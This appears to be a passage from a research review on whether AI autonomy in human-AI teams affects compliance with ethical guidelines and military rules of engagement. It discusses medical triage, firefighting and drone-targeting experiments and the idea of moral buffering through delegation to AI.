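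The clearest examples come from medicine. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing a team's behaviour with written ethical guidelines, such as military rules of engagement. The researchers tested three ways for health professionals to work with an AI when assigning hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. The AI advised on each patient, split the patients with the human, or decided about all of them. This first study was qualitative, based on interviews and on what the professionals said as they worked.

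Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) then counted how many decisions complied with the guidelines in the same kind of task. An expert had judged beforehand which decisions would comply. Twenty-one people without medical training each assessed 16 patients alone and another 16 with each version of the AI. Overall, 54% of decisions complied. Compliance was highest when human and AI shared the patients and next highest when the AI advised. When the AI decided everything, compliance was lower than in both of these conditions and not significantly different from when people worked alone.

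When the AI decided everything, the score measured its programming, and a better program would have scored higher without any change in the human. The result is therefore weak evidence that full autonomy leads to more broken rules. The gain over working alone could partly reflect practice, because everyone worked alone first and then used the three AI versions in random order.

The low overall figure also has an innocent explanation. There were too few beds to treat everyone as the guidelines required, so some participants deliberately gave a very ill but otherwise fit patient less care than prescribed, to keep an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. Scoring each decision separately counts this foresight as a violation. It would also penalize a gunner who holds fire to save ammunition for a more serious threat.

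Other research measures how people regard the division of work. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people in a simulated firefighting task worked with a more autonomous and a less autonomous agent. Moral trust, agreement and human control were all higher with the less autonomous agent. People may feel more in control without breaking fewer rules, so this result does not show whether less agent autonomy improves compliance.

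A stated rule can affect whether people take advice. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a collision-avoidance aid sometimes correctly recommended a left turn, against the basic rules for avoiding collisions. People followed that advice 61% of the time, compared with 82% for correct advice to turn right. The experiment did not vary the aid's authority, but it suggests that operators who know a rule may resist an aid that appears to break it.

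Most claims about autonomy and ROE compliance rest on accuracy experiments. Wrong recommendations led to more errors in the Tomahawk and sensor-to-shooter studies, but a student who picked the wrong missile did not break a rule of engagement. These results therefore do not show that giving machines more authority will lead to more unlawful strikes. The claim that better target recognition will make strikes more lawful also infers legality from accuracy. *Black Box Warfare* cannot settle either claim, because its published results cover approvals rather than rule violations.

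### Moral buffering

Some critics expect automation to weaken compliance even when operators know the rule and can see the target. *Moral buffering* is the idea that people use a machine to distance themselves from blame, and so take less care or accept choices they would otherwise reject. Dobos and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cummings, present it as one reason operators might rely too much on AI.

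The claim that people feel less responsible when a machine is involved is separate from the claim that they behave worse as a result. There is some military evidence for the first. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AIs. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, rose in the morally difficult situations. People who say they are less responsible may therefore still feel that they caused the outcome.

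The medical studies also had mixed results. Van der Waa and colleagues found that professionals felt less responsible when the consequences of the team's decisions appeared much later, so delay may matter as well as automation. Participants in the later study reported a lighter moral burden when the AI decided everything. This is to be expected, since they were no longer making the decisions, and it does not show that they had become careless.

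Evidence for the second claim comes mostly from studies of civilians making decisions about money. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so selfishness alone does not explain the result. But participants chose whether to involve it, and some may have done so because they already wanted to keep more. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development with over 8,000 people, who cheated more when they could delegate the act to an AI. They cheated most readily when they could give the AI a goal without spelling out what it should do.

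Fear of blame may explain weapon operators' decisions better than greed does, because they usually gain nothing from an unlawful shot. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same aid and the same scenes, telling one group that they will have to justify every shot in person and the other that a review board will examine the software, and comparing their unlawful shots. The Australian experiment offers only weak evidence on this point. Cadets did not clearly shoot more unarmed people when the labels were wrong than when they were correct, as they should have if wrong labels had given them an excuse to fire. But the labels were unreliable and nobody had to answer for a shot, so the cadets had little need of an excuse.
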